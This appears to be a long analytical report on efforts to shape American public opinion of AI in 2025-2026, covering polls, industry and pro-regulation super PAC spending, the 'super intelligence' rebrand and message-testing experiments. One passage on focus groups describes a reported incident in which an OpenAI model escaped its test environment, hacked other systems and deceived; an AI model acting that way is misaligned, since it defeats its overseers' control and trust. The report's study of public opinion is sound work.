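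The researchers then asked each person to choose between two hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, nine times. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, had either governments or technology firms write the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could measure how much each one affected people's choices. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, roughly four times the effect of who wrote the rules or where they applied.

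Chinese respondents were among the most supportive of regulation, but their preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. They did prefer government to company control, so they may take "regulation" to mean the state guiding the industry and helping it grow. Some may also have been reluctant to criticise official policy in a survey. Either way, support for regulation is a poor measure of how much people want to hold AI back.

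### Do people who know more accept more?

The deficit model predicts that people who know more about AI will be more accepting of it. Lundgren and Tallberg tested knowledge with three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). Support for regulation was higher among people who got all three right and among people who saw AI as a high risk. Trust in technology companies made no significant difference to support.

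The best-informed people wanted AI regulated more than others did. This counts against the simplest version of the deficit model, in which people want regulation mainly because they know little about AI. The comparison controlled for age, education, income and how risky people thought AI was, so the result can't be explained just by worried people reading more about AI.

The result does not show what would happen if a campaign taught people more. People who are interested in AI may learn the names of companies and also hear more about AI's failures, and the comparison did not control for interest. The three quiz questions also don't test whether someone knows how AI could help find a new drug, which is presumably what Schmidt would want to tell them. People who want AI regulated are not necessarily against it. A patient might want strict rules for AI diagnosis because she expects to rely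 on it.

It is hard to establish cause and effect from a single survey, even with elaborate statistics. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany using a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows link answers that help to predict one another. Awareness of the European Union's AI rules was associated with interest in AI and searching for information about it. Support for legal requirements was associated with political orientation and with whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate. But the researchers had prevented the software from drawing arrows from opinions to information-seeking, so the diagram could not have shown whether fear of AI had led people to look for information.

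US polls suggest that people who know more about AI tend to be both more excited and more concerned about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 44 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were excited about it and 50 percent were very concerned. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, 12 percent were excited and 31 percent were very concerned. Supporters of the deficit model can cite the greater excitement, while critics can cite the greater concern. However, respondents rated their own knowledge, and some may have misjudged it.

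Changes over time also give the model little support. The share of Americans who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026, according to Gallup, while the share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in the last year.

The best support for the model in these surveys is the difference between education levels. Eom and colleagues found that 61 percent of people with a four-year college degree supported industry funding for AI research, against 39 percent of those with no education beyond high school. But graduates may expect to gain more from AI, and a degree does not necessarily teach people how language models work.

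Some people would also still object to AI if they were better informed. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81 percent wanted to rely on both, 14 percent on the human alone and 3 percent on the AI alone. Respondents had already been asked to assume the AI was more accurate, so a campaign to prove it would add little.

### What a campaign could count as success

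A company could most easily show success by counting users, but it could raise that number without persuading anyone, for example by adding an AI assistant to software that millions of people already have to use at work. The number of users also doesn't measure acceptance of systems that people do not choose, such as one that decides which patients a doctor sees first.

A campaign that measures approval has to specify which kind of AI it is asking about. Questions about chatbots might show a rise in approval that does not extend to more powerful systems, and questions about "AI" might miss a real change in views on its use in medical scans. The campaign could also raise measured approval by several points by dropping the middle answer from its questionnaire. To guard against this, it would have to set its questions, answer options and sample before it starts, and compare people who saw its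 messages with similar people who did not.

A company can learn from a drop in protests or planning objections whether it can build, which it cannot learn from polls. But a drop doesn't necessarily mean that people have come to think well of AI. They may have given up, or the company may have offered to pay for a new school.

Trust in AI companies is the easiest measure to misread, and it may be the most tempting because it is so low. Trust can rise without a company becoming more trustworthy. The communities that nominated sites for a "chemical facility" in Louisiana seem to have trusted the company enough to cooperate, even though they did not know what it planned to build.

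In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and some of them might accept AI more readily if it did more. A campaign that reduced their support for regulation could therefore remove one of their reasons for accepting the technology, even though some campaigners might count that as success.

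## Campaigns to change public opinion of AI in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and their backers spent heavily on messages to Americans in 2025 and 2026, but most of the known money went into selling products or electing politicians. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft spent $382.8 million on television advertisements promoting AI in 2025, according to data from the measurement firm iSpot cited in Tech Brew's *Fortune favors the lobbyists*. Much of this presumably promoted chatbots and other products, so the total is a poor estimate of how much the industry spends on messages meant to raise acceptance of AI.

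### The industry's campaigns

Advertisements for data centres come closer to acceptance messaging, because their sponsors need local residents to accept the buildings. Tech Brew reports that Meta spent $6 million on television advertisements presenting data centres as a source of jobs, and that Amazon paid for similar ones in Virginia. But advertisements about jobs don't address opponents' most common worry, the cost of electricity. Microsoft and Google have addressed that worry by offering to pay more towards the higher bills their data centres cause.

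The industry's largest political group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched it in August 2025. By April 2026, the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. It wants one national set of rules for AI instead of separate state laws. According to its mission statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, it opposes policies that would hold back innovation, let China take the lead in AI or "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world", as well as the people who support those policies.

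Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI, runs ads about issues rather than candidates. As a nonprofit, it does not have to name its donors, so viewers may not be able to tell who paid for an ad. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. Leading the Future's two heads said they would "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities" and challenge what they called misinformation from ideological groups.

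At the end of August 2026, Build American AI began a campaign for data centres in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. The campaign cost millions of dollars, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, but the group gave no exact figure. The group said that driving away investment would deprive Americans of good jobs and weaken communities, and that "the loudest and most extreme voices" should not decide the country's future.

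Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* reports that Leading the Future also thinks people will worry less about AI as they use it more. Quinnipiac University found that national use rose while opinion grew more negative. This doesn't fit the group's view well, but it doesn't rule it out, because opinion might have fallen further if fewer people had used AI. The group's own poll of 1,000 registered voters was more encouraging, with 52 percent expecting AI to have a positive impact and 36 percent a negative one.

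### Campaigns for tighter rules

Public First Action is the best-funded group campaigning to regulate AI. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, lead it. The AI company Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation raised vast sums. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic's contributions had since reached $40 million, and that the group had announced in June that it had raised $80 million in all. Anthropic therefore supplied about half of the group's money.

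Public First Action says it supports state legislatures' work on AI and opposes federal attempts to freeze that work without adequate national safeguards. Stewart described the goal as "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created". This is warning messaging in that it seeks support for restricting AI, but the group does not campaign against the technology. Everything-PR's *AI's $27M Super PAC War in NY-12* (2026) points out that both camps call themselves pro-AI.

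A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, is more hostile to the industry's leaders. Two Democratic operatives founded it in June 2026 with support from union members, AI safety researchers and progressives, and its donors include current and former OpenAI employees. Shaunna Thomas, a co-founder, said that "the people who build AI want guardrails", while those who profit from it "want immunity".

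Safety groups also organise open statements, which rely on their signers' standing rather than paid airtime. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump.

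### Why many AI-funded election advertisements leave out AI

News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the Leading the Future and Anthropic networks have mostly avoided mentioning AI. It quotes an advertisement from each side. A group that Leading the Future supports told voters in Oregon that Representative Val Hoyle was standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. Anthropic's side told voters in Utah that Trump had praised Representative Celeste Maloy.

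Others have found the same. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of the industry, had collected more than 175 of these advertisements in *AI Super PACs* (2026) by August, and most did not discuss AI. The collection does not include every digital advertisement. Brown reports in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (2026) that in the Illinois primaries in March, groups funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries mostly promised to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies.

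The simplest explanation is that a super PAC wants to elect a candidate and uses whatever will win votes in that district, which is rarely AI. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that, in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39. The subject is also awkward for Leading the Future because so many voters dislike AI.

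Another reason is that the spending is partly aimed at politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending signals to other candidates what will happen if they take up AI regulation. A legislator who sees an opponent of the industry lose may drop a bill, whatever the advertisements were about. Money can therefore affect AI regulation without changing anyone's opinion of the technology.

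These elections therefore provide little evidence about acceptance messaging. If Hoyle wins after an advertisement about drug companies, the result may show that voters like politicians who stand up to drug companies, but viewers will have learned nothing about AI. The groups' win rates are also misleading because they often back incumbents, who usually win anyway. In the race for governor of Florida, both sides supported Byron Donalds, a Republican, so both could have claimed credit if he won. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help him, and Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to a federal override of state AI laws.

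The sponsors' silence about AI suggests that experienced campaigners doubted that arguing for AI would win votes. They may still have thought it could improve people's opinions of the technology.

### The renaming of AI as "super intelligence"

On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all US documents would now call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump said he disliked the word "artificial" because the technology was "pure genius". That December, he suggested "supreme intelligence".

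Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between the names "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the executive order Trump signed on September 29 cites no other consultation. The vote did not include the existing name as an option, and Trump's followers are not representative of the public.

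The order directs federal agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term, but existing rules, contracts and grants do not change. The order defines super intelligence as what US law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that people set, such as a spam filter. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

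The stated purpose of the renaming was accuracy. According to the order, the government's words should reflect "the transformative capabilities of these technologies and the limitless opportunities they create". Trump also said that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, writes that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley also wanted a name without the old one's bad associations, because they feared that the backlash against AI and data centres would hold the technology back. If Lawler is right, the renaming was meant to raise public acceptance of AI, though the order sets no target for public approval.

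Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on the day of the order, but not all of them adopted the name. Huang, who ran Nvidia until mid-November, was the most enthusiastic. He called data centres "superintelligence factories", and after saying "AI" at the White House, he corrected himself and promised to "get good at this". Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, his rocket company's AI unit, to SpaceXSI. Mark Zuckerberg, who had long used "superintelligence" for Meta's work, used the president's term on a call with investors.

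Some of the other executives kept saying "AI" while appearing with Trump. Company representatives told Lawler that they would use "SI" with the president and the federal government, and some did not expect the term to spread further. On October 8, Trump warned that the White House would consider anyone who refused the new name an "ENEMY", without explaining what that meant. A lobbyist quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) thought companies would decide that this was not "a fight you need to pick". An executive's use of "SI" is therefore weak evidence that he thinks it will win over the public.

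In a YouGov poll from the week of the order, 53 percent of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence". Many had probably just heard the new name for the first time, and people often prefer a familiar one. The poll measured which name people preferred, not whether the name changes what they think of the technology. A pollster could test that by asking one randomly chosen group about a nearby "AI data centre" and another about a nearby "superintelligence factory", then comparing how many in each group object.

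The new name is meant to make AI sound more appealing, but it may well do worse than the old one. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told the news agency AFP that if "artificial" already encourages fear, "super" seems "far more worrisome". Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, pointed out that the phrase means going beyond human intelligence, which is what AI's critics fear most. AI safety groups use the word in that sense when they call for a ban, and in early December Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress to ban superintelligence too.

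The change was also incomplete in the government's own documents. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials had mostly complied, but State Department and Energy Department pages mixed the two terms. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". On November 13, while a telecommunications failure was grounding flights across the country, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here," Mullin replied, before saying that he could not rule anything out.

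### The primary in New York's 12th congressional district

In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent millions opposing Alex Bores, and Public First Action's network spent millions supporting him. Some of their advertisements mentioned AI. Bores, a state assemblyman and former engineer at the software company Palantir, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires major AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents.

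Rogelberg puts the spending at $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him. Other counts of the money supporting him are as low as about $11 million, because news outlets include different groups. Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First's network, spent about $13 million to support him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, and a few employees of AI companies funded separate groups that backed him.

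Leading the Future's network first attacked the law, warning in an early advertisement of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". It later attacked Bores as untrustworthy, citing his support from technology billionaires, including the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Although the network wanted lighter regulation, one of these later advertisements appealed to voters' concern about safety with the question "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Jobs and Democracy PAC told voters that Bores had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written a law to hold big technology companies to account.

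Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, by 35.0 to 39.1 percent. Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them, and promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, but the winner also supported regulation, and Public First had failed to elect the candidate it backed. Kovacevich thought neither group had got what it wanted.

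A single result like this cannot show what effect any of the messages had. If the attacks lowered Bores's vote share by six percentage points and the supporting advertisements raised it by six, his result would have been the same with no advertising. The attacks might even have helped him. Before the vote, Michigan Public reported that the many messages seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field.

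Other factors may also have affected the result. A group backed by Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, spent about $10 million supporting Lasher, who also had the endorsements of the governor and the retiring congressman. Observers had expected Lasher to win. Some voters may have reacted to the spending itself, since the amounts and the donors were national news. To separate these influences, researchers would need a similar district without the advertisements, or a randomly chosen group of voters who were not shown them. The district also has the highest income per person in the country, which makes it an odd place to generalise from.

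Even a reliable estimate would be about votes for Bores, not public opinion of AI. A voter could be persuaded that AI is dangerous and still choose Lasher, who also supported AI safeguards. Another could vote for Bores because of his stance on housing, without thinking about AI.

Rogelberg called this the only race in which both sides had fought over the same seat, but they had also clashed on a smaller scale in Illinois in March. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $1 million there supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman with a fraud conviction, and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million opposing him. Jackson lost too, though voters had plenty of reasons unrelated to AI to reject him.

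### The November midterms

The general election offered fewer tests of AI super PACs' influence. The groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to Everything-PR, a trade publication that compiled other outlets' reporting. But as of October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Candidates in safe seats will probably win with or without help, so most of the victories that November are weak evidence of the groups' influence.

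The candidate Leading the Future spent the most on in the general election lost. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Its Democratic arm supported Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida, who won re-election. By early November, super PACs concerned with AI safety had spent about $44 million over the election cycle, compared with about $28 million by those on the industry's side.

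Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, but spent only about $9 million between July and late October, mostly on safer races. The news outlet Puck linked this caution to public anger about data centres and AI. If that is right, hostility to AI limited what the group thought it could usefully do, and more money would not have helped. The group may also have been saving funds for the next Congress, which will decide whether to pass a national AI law.

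### Campaign dates and the trend in opinion

American opinion of AI did not improve while the industry was advertising. National concern stayed about where it had been since 2023, and opposition to local data centres grew. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* shows that 49 percent of US adults opposed new data centres in their area in February and March 2026, while 21 percent supported them and 30 percent neither supported nor opposed them. By August, opposition had reached 61 percent.

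Build American AI's advertising campaign in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas only began at the end of August, so it cannot have caused the rise in opposition to data centres. The rise therefore does not show that the advertisements failed or backfired. Growing opposition may well have prompted the campaign, since a group has more reason to buy advertisements for data centres when people are turning against them. Campaigns often appear where opinion is already getting worse, which can make even an effective message look harmful.

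Meta's advertisements came earlier, but their timing doesn't show whether they worked either, because nobody observed the same months without them. Opposition rose by twelve points to 61 percent. The advertisements reduced opposition by four points if it would otherwise have reached 65 percent, but increased it by three if it would otherwise have reached only 58 percent. Meanwhile, companies were proposing more data centres, electricity prices were in the news and other groups were warning about AI. The national figure also mixes people in Meta's target areas with many more who never saw the advertisements.

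Supporters of warning messaging have the same problem. Public First Action raised most of its money in the months when opposition to data centres was growing, but the timing does not show that it caused any of that opposition. Most of its network's election advertisements did not mention AI, and families worried about their electricity bills had a reason to oppose data centres without hearing from a super PAC.

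Comparing Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas with similar states before and after the campaign would be an improvement, but Build American AI may have chosen those states because opinion there was already shifting. It could learn more by listing the towns it wants to reach, showing its advertisements in a randomly chosen half of them and surveying people in both halves. That would cost little compared with a multimillion-dollar campaign, and it would show whether the advertisements had won over anyone living near a planned data centre.

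## What experiments show about messages on AI

Researchers have now run more than a dozen survey experiments on AI, and most found that even a short text changes what people say about AI a few minutes later. These experiments are a better guide than the dates of the recent campaigns, which can't show whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind.

How much a message changes people's answers depends on the question. Someone who reads that AI can cut a building's energy use may come to believe that AI is good for the environment. She may still not approve of companies developing more of it, and she may want the rules for those companies to stay as strict. Messaging meant to raise acceptance has to change approval, or at least tolerance. A group that wants lighter regulation also has to change support for policies.

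### Favourable messages

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to groups that read a short text about AI and the environment or to a control group that read nothing. The favourable text predicted that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The unfavourable text warned that using AI in every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland does.

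Participants answered most questions on scales from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5 on whether AI would be good for the environment, and the favourable text raised the average by 20.5 points. But the text raised the belief that AI would be good for humanity by only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. Most readers seem to have changed their minds about AI's effect on the environment but not about AI in general. The text did create some wider goodwill, since it also raised people's willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points.

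The favourable text raised support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points and lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 4.2 points. The study's summary lists both as findings, but the evidence for the second is weak. Even on a lenient test that looked only for a change in the predicted direction, chance would produce a drop this large about 7 percent of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5 percent. Even if the drop is real, readers still favoured stricter regulation, with an average of about 37 instead of 42.

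In an American experiment in May 2024, 829 people read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another 877 read an article of about the same length on the dangers of AI, and a control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the favourable article raised the belief that AI would have good effects by 0.40 points and support for developing AI further by 0.24 points. An increase of 0.24 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. The favourable article had no detectable effect on how important people thought it was for the federal government to regulate AI.

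Very short messages have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested single sentences in a national survey before ChatGPT existed. Among people who read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, 59 percent supported developing it, compared with 58 percent of those who read no such sentence.

A communicator can also tell people what scientists think. According to psychology's gateway belief model, people who learn that scientists agree on something tend to adjust their own beliefs, and then their views on policy. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for AI. However, AI with a socially good purpose is probably the easiest kind to support. Scientists do not agree that advanced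 AI is safe, so a communicator could not honestly claim that they do.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 people in Germany a news-style article that presented AI either as progress or as a risk. Readers of the progress version trusted AI more. The experiment compared the two articles with each other, so it can't show whether the progress version raised trust or the risk version lowered it. A second experiment, in which 868 people talked to a chatbot instead, found only an indirect effect, through reduced fear.

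Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some participants read an optimistic statement from an imaginary politician, who promised to promote AI and automation and said they would raise productivity and create jobs. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points.

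That drop came entirely from people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs before they read the politician's statement. This is encouraging for supporters of acceptance messaging, because a campaign is of little use if it only pleases people who already like AI. The statement also reduced the share of people willing to sign a petition about AI by 3 percentage points, mostly because fewer chose a petition critical of AI. It did not noticeably increase support for the petition in favour of AI.

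### Warnings

In the experiments that tested both kinds of message, warnings generally had larger effects than favourable messages. Brodeur and colleagues' unfavourable text lowered the belief that AI is good for the environment by 29.4 points and the belief that it is good for humanity by 10.5. Its readers said they would use chatbots less, but they were no less interested in AI-enabled thermostats. In the experiment with mock news articles, the article on dangers reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points, nearly three times as much as the favourable article increased it. It also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points and made them a little less confident that science can solve problems.

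People may give more weight to bad news, as Schmidt believes, but the texts in these experiments differed in more than tone. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the good news was about buildings and the bad news was about AI technologies such as ChatGPT, so it is not surprising that the bad news did more to change views of AI in general. To find out whether warnings have a built-in advantage, researchers would have to match the messages for scope and for how convincing their evidence is.

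Some critics worry that warnings about extinction distract the public from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risk, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. In the third and largest experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised belief in a possible AI catastrophe by 0.25 points on a five-point scale but did not reduce concern about present harms.

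In the second experiment, people who had seen the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, and it did not recur in the third experiment. The evidence that these stories don't distract individual readers is still fairly good.

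*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that whether warnings about extinction distract institutions is a separate question from whether they distract readers. A reader can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time, but a regulator with ten investigators has to decide which problem to work on. Surveys of readers cannot measure how the warnings affect that decision.

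### Arguments with counterarguments

Most of these experiments used one-sided messages, but people in ordinary life often hear an argument together with objections to it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in all. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless. They then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a new estimate.

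In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. The main poll, of 500 people, left the counterarguments out, and 20 percent raised their estimate while 15 percent lowered it. Including counterarguments may therefore have led more people to lower their estimate than raise it. But the first poll was very small, and the two polls surveyed different people at different times, without randomly assigning them to a version.

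The polls also give reason to distrust what people say about a message. AI Impacts included a control "argument" that was introduced as a threat to humanity but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. One participant rated an argument for AI risk four out of five for compellingness, then cut his estimate of the risk from 26 percent to zero. Estimates also moved more in both directions when people used a slider than when they typed a number or pressed a button.

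The audience at the Harvard talk on existential risk became more worried even though they also heard counterarguments. The moderator raised objections with the speaker, Nate Soares, such as that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 29 of the 89 people who answered both surveys raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points, but the median rose by 20. People chose from wide bands, so a small shift in answers could move the median into the next band.

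Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it raised theirs, and none of the ten self-described experts did. Soares could answer each objection as it came up, whereas AI Impacts' participants saw counterarguments that nobody answered. This may explain why the results differ, though neither study can confirm it. The Harvard survey also had no comparison group, and Soares was one of its two authors.

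Battiston and colleagues provide firmer evidence on two-sided messages, because they assigned one at random. Their balanced statement described the future as uncertain, listed possible gains and losses, and included a promise to promote AI while protecting workers. It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 4.0 percentage points, an effect like that of a mild warning. A company that gave the public a fair account of both sides might therefore increase demand for regulation. The statement also reduced willingness to sign a petition by 3.5 points, mainly by reducing support for the pro-AI petition.

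### Which warnings might lead people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that advocates of AI regulation should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last.

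The method ranks messages against one another, so a theme's place among the six doesn't show whether it persuades people. Without a control group, the test can't show that reading about jobs makes anyone more worried or more likely to act. The results also depend on how well each message was written. A single unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, which had only three messages. Independent tests would be useful because two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which seeks to mobilise the public on AI risk.

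Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement is close to such a test, because it was about lost jobs and worse working conditions. It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, the largest effect on policy demand in the experiment, but did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups may explain why. Participants cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they rarely connected the threat to politics.

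People also act less often than they say they will. Across all the groups in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, almost 43 percent said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3 percent signed one on Change.org. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The small group that acts may be even less favourable to AI than the public as a whole.

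In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. Focus groups can show how people reason, but they are too small to measure an effect. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found the first script's warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei fairly convincing, while conservatives did not. The second script replaced those warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified and now found catastrophe plausible.

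The second script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of its effect. Researchers could run a controlled experiment to test whether real incidents persuade people more than predictions do. If they do, preventing incidents might raise acceptance more than a campaign could.

The same focus groups also heard a script in favour of AI, but didn't believe its claims about longer lives, more food and a richer economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants supported six proposals for regulation, such as requiring companies to have a way of shutting AI down in a crisis. Warning messages may therefore be able to build support for rules without convincing anyone that AI could destroy humanity.

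### The effects side by side

The experiments used different scales, so the table shows each effect as a percentage of the scale's length. A rise of 20.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100 becomes 20.5 ÷ 200, or about 10 percent. For yes-or-no questions, the figure is the change in the percentage of people who said yes. "Mock articles" refers to the American experiment of May 2024, "n.s." marks effects that were not statistically significant, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

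| What changed | Question | Experiment | Favourable message | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | Is AI good for the environment? | Brodeur and colleagues | +10.3 | −14.7 |
| Belief | Is AI good for humanity? | Brodeur and colleagues | +0.9 (n.s.) | −5.3 |
| Belief | Will AI improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | Mock articles | +6.7 | −13.3 |
| Belief | Could AI cause a catastrophe? | Hoes and Gilardi | – | +6.3 |
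| Approval | Do you support developing AI further? | Mock articles | +4.0 | −11.2 |
| Policy support | Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | Brodeur and colleagues | −2.1 (n.s.) | +2.7 |
| Policy support | Is federal regulation of AI important? | Mock articles | n.s. | +3.5 |
| Policy support | Should politicians intervene on AI and automation? | Battiston and colleagues | −2.6 | +6.7 |
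| Policy support | Should the government subsidise AI-run heating and cooling? | Brodeur and colleagues | +7.7 | −3.1 |
| Willingness to act | Would you sign a petition about AI? | Battiston and colleagues | −3.0 | n.s. |

Favourable messages changed beliefs about their own subject most. They had less effect on approval of AI as a whole and barely reduced demand for regulation. The exception among the policy questions was the subsidy, which was for the kind of technology the text had just praised. A campaign about AI in medicine might therefore win support for AI in medicine without much increasing support for data centres or more powerful models.

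Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Brodeur and colleagues' favourable text lowered support for regulation by 2.1 percent of the scale, and their warning raised it by 2.7 percent. Only the warning's effect is statistically significant, but the two effects are too close in size to conclude that only warnings change views on regulation. The warning's effect would also have just missed significance on the more common test, which looks for changes in either direction.

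### Labels, definitions and messengers

Communicators can also change the words they use for AI without changing the facts. Critics often object that language that makes AI sound human misleads people about what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this claim on 718 Americans, who each read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read about how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them".

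Human-like wording made little or no difference to people's views on losing control of AI, on safety testing or on AI's overall effect on society. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risk, and their views changed substantially, so the experiment could detect a change of opinion. However, Silva Luna and colleagues found that machine-like wording increased trust among their German readers, so the effect may depend on the text or on what researchers ask.

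None of these experiments tested "super intelligence," the Trump administration's new name for AI. The name changes how capable the technology sounds, not just how human, so it could have a larger effect than the small one Hou and colleagues' result might suggest.

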